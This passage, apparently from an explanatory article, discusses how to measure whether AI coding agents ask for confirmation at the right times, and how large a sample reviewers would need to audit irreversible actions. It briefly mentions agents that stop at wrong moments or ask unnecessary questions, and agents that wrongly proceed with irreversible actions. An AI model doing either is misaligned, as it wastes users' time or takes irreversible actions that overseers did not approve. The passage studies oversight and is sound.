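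Anthropic has a similar reservation. It takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some idea of its own uncertainty, but warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. User interruptions can't make up for these problems, because users can only interrupt mistakes they notice. A session may have no interruptions because it went well or because nobody was watching.

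To measure missed questions, someone would have to review moments when the agent acted without asking and judge whether it should have asked. ASkDAgger's random queries serve this purpose for a robot arm. Purely random review is inefficient for rare but serious actions. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent wrongly goes ahead with fewer than one in 1,000 irreversible actions, a reviewer would need to check about 3,000 of them and find no failures. At that rate, a reviewer choosing actions at random would have to go through about 375,000 to find enough irreversible ones, so it would be better to pick those out first.
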